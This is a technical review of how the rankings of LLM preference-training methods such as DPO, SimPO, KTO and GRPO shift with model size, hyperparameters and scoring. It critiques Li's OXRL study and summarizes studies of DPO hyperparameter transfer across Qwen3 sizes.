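Fresh responses don't guarantee success either. On the APPS programming problems, iterative DPO had performed worse than the SFT model it started from. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs diverge suddenly, and reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer that limits the size of updates when gradients are close to zero. Similar instability may have contributed to the earlier failure on APPS.

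The number of labels can also change the ranking. In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, Kalisz, Simons and colleagues (2026) tested online DPO on Boltz-2, a model that predicts protein structures. An accurate label in this field can require days of simulation. They scored predictions from 0 to 1 by their similarity to the known structure of one protein. With 100 labels or fewer, DPO did worse than sampling from the untrained model and keeping the best tenth, which scored about 0.60. With 1,000 labels, DPO scored about 0.71, while the simpler method stayed at about 0.60. Predicting protein structures is very different from writing text, so the number of labels at which DPO overtakes the simpler method won't carry over to language models.

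## A 2026 study in which the worst method at small size became the best at 7B

Model size was a side question in most of the experiments above. Li made it the main one. He wrote a framework called OXRL, in which every method shares the same code, and trained Qwen 2.5 models, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All the runs started from the Instruct versions, which Alibaba had already post-trained, and used GSM8K for both the training and the main test. These are the shares of test problems that the models solved:

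| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Online GRPO variant | 58.0% | not run |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

The order of the five offline methods almost turns upside down, with a rank correlation of −0.9 between the two sizes. SimPO goes from last to first and SFT from first to last. (Li ran two more online methods at 1.5B. One scored 39.6% and the other, CISPO, failed almost completely, so SimPO was the worst only among the offline methods.)

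Li concludes that model size caused the reversal and that rankings from models of 3B parameters or fewer do not predict results at 7B. But the 7B runs also used a different training technique, the scoring is sensitive to answer format, and SimPO ran with an unusual setting at every size.

### How SimPO and KTO work

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a version of DPO that needs no reference model. Write $a_\theta(x,y)$ for the average log-probability per token that the model gives a response:

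$$a_\theta(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,a_\theta(x,y_w) - a_\theta(x,y_l)\,] - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\gamma$ is the target margin by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. Averaging matters because longer responses have lower total probability. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, a 10-token response has a total log-probability of −6.9 and a 20-token response has −13.9, but both average −0.69 per token. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, one model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. Dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation.

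The SimPO loss has no reference model, so nothing in it directly stops the model from drifting. Meng and colleagues found that drift stayed small in practice, which they credit to a low learning rate, preference data from many domains and the robustness of language models. Li's runs lacked the varied data because all the training problems were grade-school mathematics.

KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses, doesn't need pairs at all. It learns from single responses labeled good or bad. With $h_\theta$ as in the DPO loss and equal weights for the two labels, the loss is

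$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y) - z_0\,]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,z_0 - h_\theta(x,y)\,]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. To compute it with little computation, the software pairs each prompt with a response to a different prompt and averages $h_\theta$ over these mismatched pairs, replacing a negative average with zero. If the model makes good responses more likely in a crude way that also shifts the probabilities of other responses, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely improves.

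DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model gets badly wrong, whereas KTO gives such examples little weight. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 0$, a good response with $h_\theta = -50$ has less than 3% of the influence on KTO training that it would have at $h_\theta = 0$. KTO should therefore cope better with mislabeled data, but it can also ignore hard examples that are correctly labeled.

### SimPO ran with an unusually small β

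Li set $\beta$ to 0.1 for SimPO, DPO, IPO and KTO, but $\beta$ multiplies different quantities in these methods. DPO's $h_\theta$ is a sum over the tokens in a response, while SimPO uses an average. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the average is one hundredth of the sum, so SimPO needs a much larger $\beta$ to have a comparable effect.

Meng and colleagues searched only 2.0 and 2.5 in their main experiments, and used 10 in a later one. Other work also stays well above 0.1:

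- *Pre-DPO* (2025) tried 2.0 and 2.5.
- *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) recommends 1.0 to 1.5.
- *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tried 0.3, 1.0 and 3.0.
- The documentation of a PyTorch library gives 2.0 as the default.

The small $\beta$ raises the margin that SimPO requires. The margin is met when the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token reaches $\gamma/\beta$. Li used $\gamma = 0.5$, so the difference had to reach 5, which means a typical token in the preferred response had to be $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as a typical token in the rejected one. In the four main settings that Meng and colleagues chose, $\gamma/\beta$ was between 0.12 and 0.8, so the required ratio was between 1.1 and 2.2.

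A target this far away also stops the loss from telling easy pairs from hard ones. Each pair's influence on training is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta\,[a_\theta(x,y_w) - a_\theta(x,y_l)])$. Take one pair that the model ranks correctly, with a difference of 0.5, and one that it ranks wrongly, with a difference of −0.5:

| Setting | Weight of the correctly ranked pair | Weight of the wrongly ranked pair |
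|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.61 | 0.63 |

With Li's setting, training keeps pushing the two responses apart almost as hard after the model has learned to order them correctly as it did before. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) makes the same point more generally, explaining that a larger $\beta$ strengthens the effect of wrongly ordered pairs and suppresses pairs that are already well separated, which makes SimPO's results very sensitive to $\beta$. In mathematics, a correct solution and a wrong one can share nearly all their words, so continuing to lower the probability of the wrong one could easily lower that of the correct one too.

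Li replies that he used each method's published defaults because practitioners usually do the same, and that tuning 20 variants would have taken too many runs. But $\beta = 0.1$ is not the published default for SimPO. He accepts that tuning could improve some of the weaker results but thinks it is unlikely to change his conclusions. That may be right for most of the variants. But SimPO trailed DPO by more than 10 points at 1.5B, and a run there at $\beta = 2$ would be an obvious check that would take little compute. If it brought SimPO level with DPO, most of the reversal would disappear.

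KTO's settings were not ideal either. Li used a learning rate of 0.000001 for every method, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, and they recommend starting at 0.000005. They also recommend a $\beta$ above 0.1 when the starting model has already had alignment training, as the Instruct models had, and they used 0.5 with Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct.

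### The effect of answer format

The scores in the first table come from strict matching. On GSM8K, the standard strict test looks for the final answer after a row of four hash signs and marks anything else wrong. Flexible extraction takes the last number in the response, wherever it is. Li reports both scores for the runs he made before he found a fault in his software:

| Method | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
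|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 10.7% | 62.9% | – | – |
| SFT | 54.7% | 55.6% | 18.0% | 44.3% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.3% | – | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.2% | – | – | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.8% | 16.5% | 42.9% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 43.1% | 6.9% | 40.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

The 3B results are barely usable as a measure of mathematical ability. Before training, the 3B model solves 10.7% of the problems under strict matching and 62.9% under flexible matching. The strict score is lower than that of the untrained 0.5B model, which scored about 20%. SFT raises the 3B model's strict score by 7 points and lowers its flexible score by 19, so even whether training appears to help depends on how the software finds the answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the same 3B model with KTO on general chat data, and it scored 60.4%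 on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt. Li's KTO model scored 15.3% under strict matching. Much of that difference is probably due to format, since worked examples show a model how to present its answer.

At 7B, SimPO ranks first of five methods under strict matching but fourth under flexible extraction, 4.0 points behind DPO. The rank correlation between the 1.5B and 7B orders is −0.9 under strict matching and −0.3 under flexible extraction.

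Li attributes SimPO's higher strict score to its having learned the required format best. He suggests that a 7B model can already do the mathematics, so the ranking depends on format, and that methods without a reference model can learn a new format more easily. But perfect formatting alone would make the strict and flexible scores equal. The strict score can be higher only if the model sometimes gives the right answer in the right place and then writes another number. For example, a response that gives the correct answer of 18 and then ends "she earns 18 dollars over 7 days" is marked correct by strict matching and wrong by flexible extraction. Flexible extraction therefore understates SimPO's accuracy at 7B, just as strict matching understates SFT's.

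If an answer counts as correct when either method finds it, SimPO would score at least 85.8% and DPO at least 85.0%. These are only lower bounds, but they don't put SimPO clearly ahead. Even the strict lead of 2.0 points is only about 1.4 times the standard error from a test of 1,319 problems. The evidence that SimPO went from far behind DPO to roughly level with it is much stronger than the evidence that it ranks first.

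The reversal between SFT and DPO holds under both scoring methods. SFT led DPO by 5.3 points at 1.5B in the corrected runs, while DPO led at 7B by 7.4 points with strict matching and 4.7 with flexible extraction. Neither method has SimPO's problem with $\beta$. This reversal is less striking than SimPO's jump from last to first, but it is stronger evidence that something changed between the two models.

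### LoRA and the seed fault

Li updated all the weights of the smaller models in the core comparison but used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, at 7B. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are long and thin, and $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries. With $r = 16$, the value Li used, $B$ and $A$ together have about 131,000 entries, or 0.8% as many. This saves a lot of memory but also restricts how the model can change.

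That restriction could help SimPO in particular. Its loss has no reference model to limit drift, and with Li's small $\beta$ it kept pushing the model to change, so limiting the available changes might prevent damage that full training would cause. To check, Li trained three 3B models with LoRA, one per method. He concludes from the comparison that model size, not LoRA, caused the reversal.

He calls this a two-by-two design, but his list of runs has no full fine-tuning at 7B. The 3B runs can show whether LoRA changes the order at that size, on a model whose scores depend mostly on format. Only the missing runs could show what full fine-tuning would have done to SimPO at 7B, because LoRA could have little effect on a 3B model and still protect a 7B one.

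The seed fault that made Li's supposedly different runs identical also weakens the 7B results. PyTorch's data sampler uses seed 0 by default, and Li's framework never changed it. After fixing this, he retrained all five offline methods at 1.5B with three different seeds each. Their order stayed the same, though SimPO's average was 4.8 points below its original score and DPO's was 2.1 points below.

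The 3B reruns provide less evidence than they first appear to. DPO has two results, 16.5% and 12.4%, and SimPO has one, 6.9%. SimPO's result and DPO's 16.5% match the original scores to two decimal places, which never happens at 1.5B, so Li may have carried them over from before the correction. If so, his statement that SimPO stays below the untrained 3B model regardless of seed is based on one run.

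Li did not repeat the 7B runs. He had trained each method at that size with two seeds, but because of the seed fault, the two runs count as only one. Correcting the seeds at 1.5B changed DPO's score by slightly more than SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B.

### The online method stops at 1.5B

The best method at 1.5B was an online version of GRPO that scores and clips each token separately, with four responses per prompt and no KL penalty. All three of its runs beat all three SFT runs, by 3.6 points on average. At 0.5B it scored 32.5% and SFT scored 34.0%, a difference within the noise of the test.

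Li attributes the improvement to the 1.5B model writing enough correct solutions to learn from. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong responses. If every problem were equally hard, 58% of groups of four would contain both at the untrained 0.5B model's success rate of about 20%, and 77% would at the 1.5B model's rate of 31%. The true shares would be lower because real problems differ in difficulty.

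The study doesn't show where the online method would rank at 7B. Li left it out at 3B and 7B because each run needed two GPUs, and he lists this as a limitation. The claim that the ranking inverts therefore covers only the offline methods. On APPS, PPO's gain over SFT increased with model size, which would favor online training at 7B. But the untrained 7B model already solves three quarters of GSM8K, so there is less room for improvement.

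The differences between the 1.5B models on GSM8K did not carry over to a harder test. Li gave five of the models trained on GSM8K a set of competition problems called MATH, and the gap between best and worst was 0.54 points, compared with 19.3 on GSM8K. The online method fell from first to fourth, with 26.6%, and DPO from fourth to fifth, with 26.5%. On the full set of 5,000 MATH problems, a single score near 26.5% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the new order is indistinguishable from chance and is not a rank reversal. On three general benchmarks, too, every 1.5B model stayed within 0.3 points of the untrained model's average, so these GSM8K scores would be very little help in choosing a method for broad use.

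### Twenty DPO variants and five seeds

Li also compared DPO with 19 variants (20 by his count, which includes DPO) at 1.5B, training each with five seeds, and found that none was significantly better. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. He concludes that changing the loss is worth about 1 point and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

Testing 19 variants makes it more likely that one will appear to win by chance, so Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. A variant needed a p-value below 0.0026 for its result to count as significant. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, but its p-value was 0.013.

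This threshold is sensible, but five seeds are far too few to meet it with a realistic difference. Li says the design had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. For a standard two-sample t-test with five runs per method, the chance of detecting 0.8 standard deviations at that threshold is about 2%. It would be only about 20% without the correction. One point is also a smaller effect than Li assumed, because DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If both methods vary that much, the calculation gives:

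| True lead over DPO | Chance of detecting it with five seeds |
|---|---|
| 1 point | less than 1% |
| 4.1 points (ORPO's measured lead) | 19% |
| 7.7 points | 80% |

About 150 seeds per method would give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point lead, and about a dozen would give the same chance of detecting a 4.1-point lead. A variant could beat DPO by a larger margin than most published improvements and still fail this test most of the time.

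ORPO's lead over DPO doesn't prove that ORPO is better either, because it is the largest of 19 noisy differences, and the largest of many tends to be an overestimate. If all 20 methods were equally good and had DPO's standard deviation, the best of the other 19 would lead DPO by about 1.9 points on average. ORPO's lead is about twice that, so it is worth testing again with more seeds.

The 1-point figure for the effect of the loss is too low for Li's own data. The median absolute difference between a variant and DPO is 2.4 points. In the corrected runs at 1.5B, the worst IPO model (52.0%) scored higher than the best DPO model (49.6%), and IPO led by 3.2 points on average. IPO also led by 2.6 points in the 20-method test.

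For 12 of the 20 methods, all five seeds ended with exactly the same training loss, which Li attributes to the fault in the sampler. Identical runs should produce identical models, and those models should have had identical test scores because he generated the answers without random sampling. Yet the standard deviation of the scores is above zero for every method. Until someone explains this, the p-values are hard to interpret.

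Meng and colleagues got a similar null result for most variants in a better-tuned comparison. They searched settings for DPO and eight alternatives, using chat data and four starting models of 7B or 8B. Six of the eight never beat DPO on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2. The two studies' results for SimPO conflict, since it beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on all four models in the 2024 paper. Meng and colleagues invented SimPO, so they had a reason to want it to win, and the tasks differ, but their $\beta$ was also at least 20 times Li's.

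### Other evidence that size changes the ranking

No independent team appears to have published a repeat of Li's experiment. The nearest available check is the GSM8K results that Meng and colleagues give for their 7B and 8B models:

| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT only | 28.1% | 21.8% | 38.5% | 22.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 38.8% | 35.3% |
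| Llama 3 8B, SFT only | 46.3% | 38.7% | 39.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

SimPO lowered the score on all four models. It beat DPO on two of them, by about a point or less, and lost by 5 to 7 points on the other two. A model size of 7B therefore doesn't guarantee that SimPO will do well at mathematics. These results don't contradict Li's, because these models were trained on chat preferences and his were trained on GSM8K itself. But they make it risky to follow his advice to prefer SimPO at 7B and above without testing it on the intended task.

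The oldest warning about small models comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022). Reinforcement learning lowered small models' average score on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense, but raised the average for large models. The large models gained only when the prompt contained no examples. With examples, they scored about the same before and after training. Bai, Jones and colleagues warn in a footnote that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

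This is cleaner evidence about size than Li's, because the effect changes sign within one model family under one training procedure, and the average covers several benchmarks. But it compares training with no training, and a method's effect on general ability could change sign with size while two training methods keep the same order. Bai and colleagues mention earlier findings that larger models fine-tune more effectively and forget less, which would explain the pattern.

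Later results suggest that the harm to small models was not an inevitable result of having few parameters. Li's 1.5B models kept their scores on three general benchmarks after training, and two of those, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, were among the seven that Bai and colleagues used. Modern small models have also been trained on far more text than those of 2022. Larger models can lose a skill too if the training data don't cover it well, as when DPO lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's GSM8K score by 19 points.

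Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a comparison closer to Li's question. They trained four Pythia models, from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion, all on the same preference data. GPT-4 then compared the models' responses with the SFT targets. One method, an offline form of PPO, gives every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. It matched DPO on every model up to Llama 13B but fell significantly behind at 30B.

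They also compared KTO with DPO without an SFT stage. The two methods performed about equally on all four Pythia models, but KTO was ahead on all three Llama models, significantly at 7B and 30B. The paper suggests that a model needs a minimum capacity before such differences appear. But Llama 7B showed a difference and the larger Pythia 12B didn't, so parameter count can't be the whole explanation. Llama models were stronger for their size, and a model's ability before alignment training may matter more than its size. Li used only Qwen 2.5, so his study can't separate the effect of size from that of prior ability.

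## DPO settings that win on small models and lose on larger ones

Li gave every method the same learning rate and did not tune the methods separately at each model size. This comparison is fair only if the best settings stay the same as models grow, and for DPO they may not. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters with DPO, varying only the learning rate and $\beta$. On chat benchmarks, the settings that did well on the two smallest models tended to do badly on the three larger ones.

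All five models went through the same SFT and then one pass over 258,622 preference pairs from an open dataset, Dolci-Instruct-DPO. The team tried the same nine combinations of learning rate ($1 \times 10^{-6}$, $2 \times 10^{-6}$ and $4 \times 10^{-6}$) and $\beta$ (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04) on every model, plus between one and nine more at each size. They scored the results on four chat benchmarks judged by a language model and seven static ones, such as GSM8K, that need no judge. To combine benchmarks, they converted each score to standard deviations from the average and took the mean.

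The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. As in SimPO, $\beta$ controls how soon training reduces the weight on a pair that the model already ranks correctly. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta g)$, where $g = h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$. Every pair starts with $g = 0$ and a weight of 0.5. Once $g$ reaches 50, the weight is 0.38 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.12 at $\beta = 0.04$. A gap of 50 is only 0.05 per token when spread over two 500-token responses. A high learning rate and a low $\beta$ both let the model move further from its SFT version, so developers need to tune the two together.

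### The best learning rate for chat fell sharply

This table gives the best combination at each size, with learning rates in millionths:

| Model | Best on chat benchmarks | Best on static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | rate 8, β 0.01 | rate 4, β 0.04 |
| 1.7B | rate 4, β 0.02 | rate 8, β 0.01 |
| 4B | rate 0.4, β 0.01 | rate 2, β 0.01 |
| 8B | rate 0.4, β 0.01 | rate 4, β 0.01 |
| 14B | rate 0.4, β 0.01 | rate 4, β 0.02 |

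For chat, the best rate was 10 to 20 times lower on the three larger models than on the two smaller ones. The best rate for the static benchmarks showed no clear trend with model size. Some of the best settings may lie outside the grid, since 0.4 was the lowest rate tested at 4B and 8B, and 0.01 was the lowest $\beta$ tested at any size.

A bad choice of settings can more than erase DPO's gains. At 4B, the best of 16 combinations rated about 295 Elo points above the worst. Elo differences predict win rates, and this one means the best combination should win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate. If the best combination produced that 176-point gain, the worst one is about 119 points below the SFT model and would beat it only a third of the time.

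Mahadik and colleagues then ranked the nine shared combinations by their chat benchmark results at each model size and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.70 between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, and 0.48 to 0.82 among the 4B, 8B and 14B models. All six correlations between one of the two smaller models and one of the three larger ones were negative, from −0.72 to −0.13.

The best learning rate for chat is lower for the larger models, which probably explains most of this. The shared learning rates run from 1e-6 to 4e-6. The best rate for the small models is at or above the top of that range, and the best rate for the larger models is below the bottom. Within the range, a higher rate therefore tends to help the small models and hurt the larger ones, which is enough to reverse much of the ranking.

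The individual correlations are imprecise. With nine combinations, a correlation must reach about 0.70 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so −0.13 is indistinguishable from no relationship. The team also trained each combination with only one seed. Random variation between runs usually pulls correlations toward zero, so it is unlikely to explain six negative ones, although these come from only five sets of runs and are not independent.

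The team measured the practical cost as regret. They took the best combination at one size and applied it at another, where a regret of 0 means that it was still the best of the nine and 1 means that it was the worst. On all 11 benchmarks together, a rate of 4 millionths with a $\beta$ of 0.01 was the best shared combination at both 0.6B and 1.7B. Its regret was 0.997 at 4B but only 0.287 at 8B, so a bigger jump in size did not mean a bigger loss. (Some of the other regrets need caution. The paper lists the same best combination for 8B and 14B, but gives a regret of 0.028 for carrying the 8B choice to 4B and 0.251 for carrying the 14B choice there.)

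### Size was not the only thing that changed

The training software also changed between 1.7B and 4B, where the rankings reverse. The team trained the two smaller models with ordinary data-parallel software and the three larger with DeepSpeed, which splits a model across several GPUs. This could matter because rounding cancels many small updates to 16-bit weights, so the updates have to be larger. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, found that the best learning rate is higher when training updates 16-bit weights directly than when it keeps a 32-bit copy, especially for DPO. In an SFT test on a 6.7B model, their procedure chose a rate eight times as high for 16-bit weights.

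DeepSpeed normally keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. The Qwen3 runs used a 16-bit format, but the paper doesn't specify whether the two smaller models also had a 32-bit copy. If they didn't, some of the drop in the best learning rate came from the difference in software. That difference can't explain the whole drop, because the best rate on the 11 benchmarks together kept falling among the models trained with DeepSpeed, from 2e-6 at 4B to 1e-6 at 8B and 4e-7 at 14B. Repeating the 1.7B runs with DeepSpeed would test this directly.

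The rankings also depend on model family. The team ran the nine shared combinations on three Llama models and compared each with the Qwen3 model closest in size. Across all 11 benchmarks, the rankings correlated at 0.67 for the smallest pair, −0.67 for Llama 3B and Qwen3 4B, and −0.40 for the two 8B models. Qwen3 is the only family with enough sizes to show a trend, so the size at which its rankings reverse may not apply to other families.

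Settings for other methods seem to carry over better. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained 0.5B and 7B Qwen 2.5 models with GRPO on GSM8K, using five random combinations of settings. The rankings of these combinations at the two sizes had a correlation of 0.90, with only one neighboring pair swapped. Two random orderings of five would agree at least that well about 4% of the time. The failures they noticed resemble those of DPO, since learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ could look good on the small model but overfit the large one.

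For SFT, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a formula for the best learning rate for each of the Qwen and Llama model families. Using one family's formula on the other barely changed validation loss, the loss on examples held back from training. Validation loss is a weaker test than chat benchmarks would be, because it predicted benchmark results poorly in the DPO experiments.

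### Changing the preference data

Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine shared combinations with UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. The table shows the best combination on all 11 benchmarks and the regret from using one dataset's choice on the other:

| Model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
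| 0.6B | rate 4, β 0.01 | rate 4, β 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | rate 4, β 0.01 | rate 4, β 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | rate 2, β 0.01 | rate 4, β 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | rate 1, β 0.01 | rate 4, β 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | rate 1, β 0.01 | rate 4, β 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 0.6B, using the best DPO settings from one preference dataset on the other did not reduce performance. At 8B and 14B, the best of the nine combinations on each dataset was the worst on the other. A researcher who checked only the smallest model would have concluded that the best DPO settings don't depend on the preference data.

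The cause may be the length of training rather than the content of the data. One pass over UltraFeedback took about 469 updates, compared with 2,031 for Dolci. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough measure of how far training can move the weights. At 8B and 14B, this product is nearly the same for the best UltraFeedback combination (0.00188) and the best Dolci one (0.00203). The larger models may therefore do best with a certain total amount of training. A run on 60,000 Dolci pairs would separate the effect of training length from that of content.

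### Very small models can mislead the judge

Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B separately judged the same chat responses. Their overall rankings of the nine combinations correlated at 0.90 for the 1.7B model, 0.98 for 4B, 0.90 for 8B and 0.95 for 14B, but at −0.27 for 0.6B.

The team suggests that the 0.6B model's responses differed too little for the judges to tell them apart reliably. The judges disagreed most on Elo, where their rankings correlated at −0.73, but still agreed moderately on ArenaHard, at 0.53. Averaging several benchmarks increased the judges' agreement on the larger models. At 14B, their rankings correlated at 0.95 on all four benchmarks combined, but at only 0.45 on MT-Bench alone.

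This weakens the chat correlation of 0.70 between 0.6B and 1.7B, which uses the Qwen judge's scores. The Gemma judge ranked the 0.6B combinations quite differently, so the rankings at the two sizes might not have agreed under Gemma.

Some measures that take less compute than benchmarks were also unreliable. Reward accuracy, the share of training pairs that the DPO model itself classifies correctly, tracked benchmark scores only on the small models. When the team ranked learning rates within each value of $\beta$, reward accuracy correlated with the 11-benchmark score at 0.95 for the 0.6B model and 1.00 for the 1.7B model, but at −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11 for the 4B, 8B and 14B models. These figures are rough because there were only a few learning rates for each $\beta$, but a researcher who validated the measure on small models would have had good reason to trust it. Validation loss was unreliable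 even on the smallest model, where the combination with the lowest loss was the worst for chat.

### How carried-over settings can reverse two methods

Mahadik and colleagues compared settings within DPO, not different methods. An invented example shows how the same problem could affect a comparison of methods. Suppose methods A and B can each use a high or a low learning rate, with these made-up scores:

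| Method and learning rate | 1.7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| A, high | 62 | 66 |
| A, low | 57 | 76 |
| B, high | 59 | 70 |
| B, low | 58 | 72 |

A researcher tunes methods A and B at 1.7B. Both do best with the high learning rate, and A wins by 62 to 59. The researcher lacks the resources to tune again at 14B, so they keep the high rate for both, and B wins by 70 to 66. A would have won at 14B too, by 76 to 72, if the researcher had tuned both methods there. Reusing the high rate makes it look as if B overtakes A as models grow.

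In general, let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be the points that each method loses at the larger size because of its carried-over settings. Then

$$\text{measured lead of A} = \text{tuned lead of A} - (\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

In the example, A's measured lead is 4 − (10 − 2) = −4. The order changes only if A loses more than B and the difference exceeds A's true lead. If both methods lose the same amount, their order stays the same, however bad the settings are. Giving both methods identical settings therefore doesn't prevent a reversal, because one may tolerate them better. The Qwen3 experiments show that bad settings can lower DPO's performance substantially, but they don't measure this drop for another method, so it is unclear how often such false reversals happen.

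Li's study may have this problem. His learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is at most a quarter of the rate that the later study found best for DPO on chat at 1.7B. If Qwen 2.5 behaves like Qwen3, his rate may have lowered DPO's score at 1.5B, where DPO lost to SFT, just as an unusually small $\beta$ may have lowered SimPO's. The effect at 7B is harder to guess because he used LoRA there, and in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for updating all the weights.

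Gorbatovski and colleagues avoided this problem by retuning every method at each model size, so the lead of pairwise over pointwise losses at 8B can't come from settings chosen at 3B. The lead also doesn't depend on a single lucky combination of settings, because every pairwise method still beat every pointwise one on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 when they averaged each method's three best combinations.

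### Short runs on the target model

Instead of tuning on a smaller model, a developer can start several runs on the target model, stop them early and finish only the most promising. Mahadik and colleagues tested this by comparing the ranking of combinations after about 30% of training with the final ranking:

| Model | Dolci, all 11 benchmarks | UltraFeedback, chat benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
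| 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 8B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 14B | 0.63 | 0.65 |

All ten correlations are clearly positive. At 4B on Dolci, the combination that led at this point also finished best, whereas the one carried over from 1.7B finished almost last. The early ranking was least reliable at 14B, where mistakes are most expensive, so it is safer to keep several candidates than to pick one winner. The stopping point can matter too. On UltraFeedback, the 1.7B model's ranking after 20% of training had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final one.

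These early results came from runs scheduled for the full length, so after 30% of training the learning rate was still at 78% of its peak and would have declined to zero by the end. A short run that reduces the rate to zero within 600 steps might produce a different ranking.

The search would take a moderate amount of compute. Training nine combinations for 30% of a run each is equivalent to 2.7 full runs. The 14B runs averaged about 165 GPU-hours, so the total would be roughly 450 GPU-hours, plus evaluation. The team's ten full runs at 1.7B took 315 GPU-hours. Comparing two methods fairly would require a separate search for each.

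Chen, Villar and Hayou propose a procedure that takes even less compute. They try several learning rates while training only the model's last block (one of its repeated layers), then scale the best rate down for the whole model. For a model with 32 blocks, they divide the rate by 32 if training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, or by about 5.7 if it doesn't. Testing five rates on a 6.7B model took about half the GPU time of one full run. This scaling rule held approximately for DPO at 1B and 7B. But the procedure doesn't tune $\beta$, and it selects the rate mainly by training loss, which may predict chat quality no better than validation loss did on Qwen3.

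## Methods that lead early in training and fall behind later

In reinforcement learning, the methods that lead early in training sometimes finish behind others, so researchers who stop runs early to save compute may choose the wrong method. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems that a program can check. Some methods improved quickly and then leveled off, while others started slowly and ended higher. The team proposed a formula for predicting a method's later performance from the earlier part of a run, and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL.

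The evaluation used 1,000 problems held back from the training set. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each problem 16 times, and the pass rate was the share of correct answers.

### A formula for pass rate and compute

Pass rate tends to follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

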